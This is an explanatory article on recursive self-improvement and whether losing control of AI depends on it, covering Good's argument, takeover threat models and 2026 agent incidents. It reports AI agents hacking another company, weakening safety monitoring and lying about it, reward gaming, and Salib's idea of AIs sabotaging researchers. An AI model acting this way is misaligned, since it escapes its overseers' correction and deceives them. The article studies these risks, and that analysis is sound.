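# Recursive self-improvement in AI: whether loss of control depends on it, and the evidence that it happens

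## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce better AI systems, and the gains make the next round of improvement more effective. Some theorists expect it to end in an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities grow at an accelerating rate until machines far surpass people. The idea dates from the 1960s and stayed mostly speculative for decades because programs could do little AI research. They now do a good deal of it, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope that automated researchers will find out how to make AI follow human intentions, a problem called alignment, while many safety experts fear that other capabilities would advance faster than that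 work.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI models to the building of AI models. Others reserve the term for fully autonomous development, or for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

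### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as the basic case for an explosion. It takes Good only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
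2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided, as Good (1965) adds, that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

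The claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is nearly true by definition. People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design something better than itself. An explosion requires more than one such improvement, and the definition doesn't guarantee that each generation will add as much to the skill of designing machines as the generation before. Chalmers named the extra premise the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

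J. Storrs Hall questioned the logic of that premise in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). He pointed out that if humans can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, the machine can build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either humans or the machine can improve themselves without limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" because new ideas may become harder to find, or a shortage of some other input may stall the process.

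Good opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument as a reason to avoid building one.

### Seed AI

Good starts with a machine already smarter than any human. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts instead with a weak system that can work on its own design. He called this a seed AI, an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

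Yudkowsky's main addition is that the capacity to improve must itself improve. He divides any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. Evolution worked on the genes of early humans, and human brains work on culture. He calls these processes weakly self-improving, because the content developed at an accelerating pace while the improver stayed roughly the same. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content feed directly back into the improver's intelligence. Accelerating progress alone is therefore not evidence of recursive self-improvement, since human culture accelerated for thousands of years with much the same brains.

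Yudkowsky was also fairly cautious about how soon the feedback would matter. An upgrade might let a seed AI improve a component it had already worked on, and the process could stop there. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, and he warned against counting on recursive self-improvement as an easy way to get an intelligent machine in the first place.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the same distinction into symbols. At version $k$ of a system, an improver $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ takes some target $X^{(k)}$, uses feedback $\Phi^{(k)}$ about how well it performs, and returns a new version:

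$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

The target can be an answer, a model or the software around a model. Improvement is recursive when the target includes the improver, $\mathcal{I}$. If $\mathcal{I}$ stays fixed, the system can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at improving, as a chess program can when it runs the same training routine every night.

### How a modern AI system is made

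Yudkowsky imagined one program rewriting itself, but *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes present practice as many specialised tools that each automate part of AI research.

An AI system is built around a base model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The model's abilities depend on computation (how many chips run, and for how long), data (the text, code and other material it learns from) and algorithms (the methods that turn computation and data into ability). Better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles both its computation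 and its algorithmic efficiency has four times the effective compute.

Training usually begins by having the network predict the next piece of text and adjusting its parameters to make the predictions more accurate. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers also build a harness around the finished model, which consists of the prompts, tools and code that let it act as an agent, taking actions and observing the results until the task is done. They evaluate the system to find out what it can do and to decide what to change next.

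An AI can take over human work at nearly all of these points. Models can write training data, score the answers of other models, search for better algorithms, and run and analyse tests. An agent can also edit its own harness, because the harness is ordinary text and code. Computation is a partial exception, since better software can use chips more efficiently but somebody still has to manufacture the chips.

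The human work also includes deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's coding agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) similarly reports that Claude, the company's model, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. It lacks research judgement, the skill of choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to abandon an approach.

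Cunningham and colleagues draw the whole process as a loop. Better algorithms make more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Each link has its own measures:

- Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate.
- A capabilities index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, so that models from different years can be compared.
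- Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time.
- Returns to research effort are how much AI software improves when the research effort put into it doubles.

### A ladder of cases

At the lowest level, AI is a tool in AI research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company said had helped to engineer itself. OpenAI's researchers were using Codex to speed up their own projects, as they might use any good software. Turing Post points out that a model that writes a training script has contributed to AI development, but that saying the contribution makes the next round more effective is a stronger claim.

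At the next level up, AI does most of the research under human direction. In one Anthropic project, people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules. AI agents then worked on the problem and designed every experiment.

The closed loop, which ranks higher still, is an improvement cycle in which no human chooses the goal, judges the result or approves the next step. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records two relevant milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. "Adequacy" is the first point at which machines can just barely keep a field going without humans. "Supremacy" is the point at which removing the humans would raise productivity. A company that closed the loop between these two points could make slower progress than if it had kept humans involved.

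The top rung is a loop that accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computation. This rung concerns speed, whereas the lower ones concern how much people still do. A closed loop may slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and progress may accelerate at a company where people still make the decisions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls a compounding speed-up of the companies' own productivity the "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, and an AI that autonomously designs its successor the "maximalist" one.

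### Why "self-improving" names such different things

Technical papers use the label even more freely than companies do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" used for very different goals. It sorts the work along two axes, the first of which is what the system improves.

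| What the system improves | Typical method | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour while in use | A model criticises and rewrites its answer, or an agent edits its harness | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model trains on data or rewards that it generated | 340 |
| The evaluator | A system strengthens the judge or test that defines "better" | 318 |
| The research process | A system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers algorithms | 139 |

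The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how far the loop is closed. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the outcome and control release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

The term "self-improving" covers several different processes, and showing that one works is only weak evidence that the others do. A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake loses the gain when the conversation ends. An agent that rewrites its own harness keeps the change for later tasks, and a system that discovers a better training algorithm can affect future models.

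Nearly all the papers study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement would also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. The counts are only a rough guide to the field, because they depend on the search terms and include companies' internal work only where the companies have published it. The survey's closed category is weaker than a fully closed loop, because it takes the objective as given. One system in the survey ran several rounds of model training over multiple weeks with no person in the loop, but people had set its objective.

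A smaller count in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Of 45 self-improving systems, 69% improve against a target that a program can check automatically, such as a suite of software tests. Tasks with such targets are called verifiable tasks. The improver in these systems is almost always a fixed program, so "the loop improves the system but nothing ...", which is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's terms.

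### Three claims to test

The concern behind much of this debate is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that matter to their future. Anthropic believes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of it. How much hangs on recursive self-improvement depends on three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Advanced AI requires AI that improves itself.
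2. Loss of control requires AI that improves itself.
3. Nobody has observed a self-improvement loop at work.

Whether recursive self-improvement already happens depends heavily on what the speaker means by it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own underlying ability to improve. Doing so is much harder to show than AI helping with AI research, which plainly happens.

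One claim can also be true when the others are false. Suppose human engineers, with no help from AI, train a system that plans better than they do, and it copies itself onto servers nobody can shut down. No AI has improved any AI, so the claim that nobody has observed a self-improvement loop could still be true. But the other two claims are false, because the engineers have built an advanced AI and lost control of it.

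## Whether losing control of AI requires machines that design better machines

The engineers in that example lost control of a machine that no other machine had improved. Some people think such a case is impossible, or too unlikely to worry about. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People can control any machine that is no smarter than they are.
2. People cannot build a machine that is smarter than they are.
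3. So a machine smarter than people could come only from machines that design better machines.
4. So people can lose control of AI only if machines design better machines.

Some people argue that superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything) would need recursive self-improvement, that nobody knows how to make that work, and that the danger is therefore remote. This argument appears in full mainly in informal debate. The closest academic version is a model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* by the economist Joshua Gans (2018). In the model, an AI starts with no power over anyone and can gain power only by switching on other AIs. Gans finds that it would choose not to, and infers that people would stay in control. That inference holds only if an AI is harmless until it starts to improve itself.

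In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) notes that standard accounts of AI catastrophe often include self-improvement, but that it "is not a necessary condition for doom", because people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without help from AI. I. J. Good's account also contradicts the premise that people cannot build anything smarter than themselves, because in it people build the first ultraintelligent machine.

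### Controlling machines no smarter than people

Whether people can stop a machine depends on more than its intelligence. A computer worm has no intelligence, but its author may still be unable to stop it once it has spread.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards alongside capability as conditions for an AI to threaten humanity's future on its own. They argue that systems well short of human ability in many fields can still be hard to control, if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. They describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do, $C_{\text{AI}}$, and the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt it, $C_{\text{control}}$:

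$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula yields no numbers. A wider gap does not necessarily mean that people have lost control, since the existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary. But the gap can widen without any machine becoming smarter. If a hospital handed its scheduling to an AI and then dismissed everyone who knew how to do the job by hand, it would be less able to do without the AI, even though the AI had become no more capable.

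The number of machines matters too. Salib notes that people could run millions of copies of a human-level AI and let them coordinate freely, and that together the copies might simulate superintelligence even though none would be smarter than a person.

A defender of the premise could narrow it to the claim that people can control a single system of human ability if they isolate it and watch it closely. That claim is plausible, but it can't support the general conclusion because it doesn't cover AI that companies run in many copies and connect to the internet.

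Great harm is also different from loss of control. Salib thinks AI short of superintelligence could be as dangerous as a pandemic or a nuclear war. People might survive a disaster on that scale and still be able to shut down the systems that caused it.

### Building machines smarter than people

One argument that people cannot build anything smarter than themselves rests on the principle that no designer can design its own superior. If that principle were true, it would also apply to machines. A human-level machine could not build anything smarter than itself, so recursive self-improvement, the one route to danger the argument was meant to leave open, would never carry AI past people.

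The other possible reason is that people have particular limitations, such as slow thought and short working lives, and a machine without those limitations might design what people cannot. But the people who built that machine would already have made something that thinks faster or works longer than they do, and so outdoes them in the respects that matter for designing machines.

The premise looked stronger when programmers had to write out every step of what a program did. Engineers who train a neural network don't do this, and they don't need to have the skill the network learns. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

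### Routes that need no self-improvement

If humans could lose control of AI by even one route that doesn't involve self-improvement, then loss of control doesn't require self-improvement. How likely each route is, and whether AI would take it soon, are separate questions.

People could lose control of AI most directly by building a superhuman system with the wrong goals. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. None of these claims depends on whether people or machines design the system. Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of a seed AI, co-wrote the argument.

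Joe Carlsmith gives a more detailed argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems with advanced capabilities that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans. For almost any goal, a system will do better if it stays switched on and has more money and computing power. A system whose goals differ from what people want may therefore resist correction, even though it has no interest in power for its own sake. Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps:

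1. People become able to build such systems.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that keep to their designers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems seek power in harmful ways.
5. The problem grows until people everywhere have lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

He first put the probability of the whole chain by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. None of the steps depends on whether AI helped to design the systems. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this kind of reasoning does not imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

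Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's preferences, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers can train a system towards anything they can measure, but what people want is often hard to measure. For example, a police force wants less crime and can measure reported crime, which also falls if victims stop reporting. In his scenario, AI systems run more of the economy and government, and the measured results keep improving while what people care about gets worse. People gradually lose the ability to notice the problem or change course.

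In the second half of Christiano's essay, training also produces systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to perform well while people are testing it. Many of these systems might then fail together during a war or another crisis, when people depend on them most. Neither this scenario nor the one in the first half requires any one machine to be superintelligent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI does the work instead, people lose that influence, even if each decision to hand over a task was sensible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing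 the AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. The disagreement is over whether those protections would last when organisations that keep them have to compete with ones that don't.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano returned to the problem of measurement in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

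Salib describes an older and simpler case of the same fault. Researchers trained programs to play video games and penalised them for being killed. The programs found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before defeat, so they avoided the penalty without playing better. Google DeepMind's public list of such failures had 83 entries in May 2024.

Christiano told his audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals of their own would "call the shots", and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He gave several figures that month, and they measure different things:

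- If development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip".
- The chance of a takeover in the next year is about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- The chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year is one in three without a slowdown, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

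The one-in-three figure is about what AI could do, so it can be higher than the chance of a takeover in the same period. All the figures are personal judgements. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but gave the interview to Patel as a private citizen.

The training problem that Christiano describes doesn't depend on self-improvement, because a company can reward the wrong thing in a model designed entirely by people. But someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion has grounds to doubt his short timetable. In the interview he discusses how companies would train AI during such an explosion, and he bases his proposals on the assumption that one may be close.

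### What self-improvement would add

Self-improvement would leave people less time to respond. Suppose a company needs three months to find a fault in a model, agree on a remedy, retrain the model and test it. If new generations arrive yearly, the company can do this four times before the next one, but if they arrive monthly, two more will have appeared before it has repaired the first. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, fears that if companies succeed in building self-improving superintelligence, progress may go "from merely fast to uncontrollable".

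Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. Competition would then keep the companies from slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

People would also understand the successors less well. Developers already struggle to tell what goals a network has learned, because the goals are spread across billions of parameters, but they at least know how and why they chose the data and training method. If AI agents made those choices, people would have to reconstruct the reasons from the agents' records, or ask the agents.

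Errors could also pass from one generation to the next, because models help to train other models. A model that gives high marks to answers that merely sound right will train its successor to produce such answers, and the successor may then score answers for the generation after it. If, for illustration, each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the intended goals and nobody corrected any errors, the chance of preserving them through ten handovers would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Developers can stop errors from being passed on by testing every generation against a standard that no model in the series helped to set, if they have such a standard.

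The same process could strengthen control, since AI that speeds up research can speed up safety research. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to judge the work of systems they do not yet have good reason to trust.

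These effects matter more if people lose control because one very capable system escapes correction than if they lose it gradually by depending on AI. Gradual dependence could happen with AI not much better than today's if institutions adopted it widely enough.

### An AI's own control problem

Self-improvement might also happen, or become possible, without people losing control. Gans and Salib both argue that an AI considering building a more capable successor would face the problem people face now, which is that the new system might not share its maker's goals and might be too powerful to stop.

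Gans bases his version on a model of a "jungle economy", in which the strong simply take what the weak have. He ranks people by strength $s$, from 0 to 1, and a person of strength $s$ holds resources $f(s)$. An AI built to make paperclips starts at strength 0 and can raise its strength to $y$ at a cost of $c(y)$. What it has left for paperclips is everything it can take from people weaker than $y$, minus the cost of becoming that strong:

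$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

If each increase in strength brings in more than it costs ($f(s) > c'(s)$ for every $s$), the AI does best by taking everything ($y = 1$).

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would spend all the resources on becoming stronger still. That would leave no paperclips, so the paperclip AI does better by never switching the specialist on. It would still switch on research AIs, because in the model they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them. Some self-improvement therefore goes ahead while people stay in control.

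The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Gans raises the possibility of an AI that improves itself directly and stays committed to its original goal. In that case the danger returns, and he says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible. Research and power are also much easier to separate in the model than they would be in practice, where research into computer security, for instance, can provide the means to break into computers.

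Salib drops both of Gans's assumptions and examines how an AI could make a successor share its goals. He describes the AI's incentives with words such as "fear", but notes that his argument doesn't require AIs to have real mental states. The obvious method is to give the successor the same training objective. But if that objective counts only the paperclips each system makes for itself, the two are rivals. Even if they share a single objective, the successor may learn a different goal from it.

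In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained a system to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. There were always fewer keys than chests during training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the system collected all the keys, although half were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as well as chests. An AI cannot easily copy a goal of this kind into a successor, because it cannot locate the goal in its own network any better than people can.

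Other methods have drawbacks too. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but a copy whose goal refers to its own output would compete with the original. Seeking faster hardware is safer for the AI, but it might involve building a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

Whether an AI would hold back also depends on what it can do. Salib considers the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so and to align a successor with its own goals. These could emerge in six different orders:

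| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI would do | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improve for a while, then pause until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improve as far as it can | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Hold back until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Hold back until it can also improve | Low |
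| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improve as far as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improve as far as it can | High |

Salib expects AI to gain abilities in order of difficulty. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore thinks an AI would most likely recognise the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last. He predicted that progress would level off at roughly the human level, at least if the AIs could influence it, and that people would then have a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment were easy enough for an AI to learn earlier, he argues, people would probably solve it soon too.

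Salib's reasoning applies to an AI that decides for itself whether to build a successor, but at present companies make that decision. He excludes narrow systems that people use as tools to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger. The agents that now do AI research are broader than the tools he had in mind, but people still set the objectives and approve the large training runs. OpenAI's growing use of agents in its research suggests that they are not generally reluctant to help build successors. Perhaps they lack the lasting goals that would give them a reason to refuse.

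An AI might also go ahead despite the risk. Salib notes that companies tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. An AI that expected to be replaced anyway might prefer a successor it had helped shape.

Salib suggests that AIs that hold back from improving themselves might also cooperate to stop people from building better AI, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from superintelligence. But people who could no longer do their own research because machines were secretly sabotaging it would already have lost a good deal of control.

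### What AI agents have done so far

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Benton recounts the best-known incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR's president discussed the hack before a US Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). In two later cases, which ABC News reported in October, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might merely have been too persistent in their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

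Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own records and found no other case as serious.

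These incidents show that agents can do damage that their developers neither ordered nor expected, in companies where people still direct the research. Earlier models had helped develop the ones involved, so the incidents are imperfect evidence about AI without self-improvement, but they did not require a closed loop of AI improving AI.

The incidents also fall well short of loss of control, because the companies were able to investigate them and change their systems afterwards. It is less reassuring that Anthropic's first search missed a case from January 2026, which the company found only in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR.

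People also disagree about what the incidents reveal about the models' goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one critic complained about a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why the models carried on despite any signs that the systems were real. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take a much darker view of the OpenAI incidents and describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

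A model can behave well nearly all the time and still be dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (RohanS, 2026) is about 90% confident that today's AI does roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He still believes that misbehaviour on the tiny remainder makes an existential catastrophe more than 10% likely. On his view, the 2026 incidents are small examples of what could go wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AI that consistently has large-scale unintended goals, and that rare lapses mainly make such AI more likely. The 2026 incidents would then matter mainly for what they might lead to.

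Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment and automated AI research as separate threats, so the company does not assume that misalignment can cause harm only after AI research is automated. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

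The reviewers, who work at METR, also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Better evidence may be hard to get at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

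Models' limited capability is only temporary protection, because companies are working to make them more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. But the protection would weaken with each more capable model even if people did all the design work.

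## Machines that outperform the people who built them

The claim that people cannot build anything smarter than themselves can be partly checked against history. Since the 1950s, people have built machines that play games, translate and prove theorems, and several became better at the job than anyone who worked on them. Sceptics reply that each machine is good at only one thing, or that "smarter" has no clear meaning.

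### Larson's and Kelly's objections

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, gives the fullest version of the first reply in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His target, as The Wire Science describes it, is the belief that superintelligence and an intelligence explosion are inevitable. Larson doesn't say that human-level AI is impossible. According to The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, he calls it a "scientific unknown" that would take fundamental breakthroughs. His argument goes roughly like this:

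1. Intelligence depends on abduction, the ability to guess a good explanation out of a practically unlimited number of possible ones.
2. Existing programs either apply rules (deduction) or find patterns in data (induction).
3. Nobody knows how to turn abduction into a program.
4. So nobody knows how to build a machine with general human intelligence, let alone more of it.

One of his examples is Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits when plenty of data seemed to support the old system. Copernicus did not get the idea from the accepted rules or from the observations.

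Larson accepts that machines outdo people at particular tasks. In Mind Matters' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won’t Happen* (2024), he remarks that nobody can beat a calculator at arithmetic. He thinks success at games is similarly uninformative, because a game like Go has fixed rules and a stated objective, and both players can see the whole board. Larson denies that a busy Manhattan street, which has no such rules or objective, is just a bigger version of Go.

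The premise that no designer can ever build its superior is a much stronger claim than Larson's argument. Its main support is that nobody has yet built a machine generally smarter than people. Shortform, a site that summarises books, gives the obvious answer that the technology may not exist yet.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it smarter than people. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any one machine to exceed them in all, because every design involves trade-offs.

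A machine is clearly superior to a person if it scores higher on every kind of ability. If it is ahead on some abilities and behind on others, the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and there are no agreed weights. Kelly is right that every machine so far is better than people at some things and worse at others.

But his objection also undermines the premise, because if "smarter" has no meaning, neither does "no designer can build anything smarter". A machine also doesn't have to be better at everything to be dangerous or to help build better AI, so it is more useful to ask what each machine was better at and where that advantage came from.

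### From draughts to Go

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published an early and well-documented case in 1959. He had written a program that played draughts, which Americans call checkers. Samuel supplied the rules, a procedure for looking several moves ahead, and a list of 38 features of a position that might matter, such as control of the centre. The program judged positions partly by a weighted sum of 16 of these features at a time:

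$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{16} f_{16}$$

Samuel didn't know what the weights should be, so he had the program find them by playing against a copy of itself. Looking ahead gave the program a better estimate of a position than the formula alone, and it adjusted the weights to bring the two estimates closer together. When the learning copy won, the other copy adopted its weights. The program also dropped features that seemed useless and tried others from the list. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play a program could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote it.

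That refutes the premise for one skill, but the program's superiority was very narrow. Samuel was not a champion, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. It could only play chess, and it learned very little. Its engineers built special chips that could examine about 200 million positions a second. With help from grandmasters, they also worked out, largely by hand, how the machine should score thousands of features of a position. None of the engineers could play chess at anything like Kasparov's level. Their scoring rules were cruder than a grandmaster's judgement, but the machine applied them to far more positions than a person could consider. A machine can therefore outperform its designers through speed alone, even when they have written out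 nearly everything it does.

This approach didn't work for Go, because the game has far more possible positions and nobody had managed to write good rules for scoring them. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to score positions itself. The engineers designed its neural networks, the search that used them and the training method. They trained one network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

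A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. After three days of playing itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, and became stronger than the best existing programs at all three. Each game still needed its own trained network, because one trained on chess could not play Go.

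Even within a single game, superhuman play can have weaknesses. In 2023 researchers trained a program to search for them in KataGo, a Go program with a design similar to AlphaZero's. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick it found and beat KataGo in 14 out of 15 games.

### Why self-play is not self-redesign

AlphaZero's self-play comes close to the idea of a machine that improves itself. Each round of training has four steps:

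1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, together with a prediction $v$ of who will win.
2. A search uses the network to explore what might follow, and produces better probabilities, $\pi_a$.
3. The program plays the game to the end against itself, choosing moves by the search, and records the result $z$ as $1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw or $-1$ for a loss.
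4. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to make the following quantity smaller:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differed from the search's. The third discourages very large parameters. The next round starts with a better network, which improves the search, which in turn gives the network better moves to imitate.

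So the gains from each round help the next one, as they do in recursive self-improvement. But most of the improver stays fixed, because DeepMind's engineers wrote the search, the structure of the network and the formula for $\ell$, and training changes none of them. AlphaZero changes only the numbers that its instructions operate on. In 1947 Alan Turing imagined a machine that would learn by modifying its own instructions, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026) recounts.

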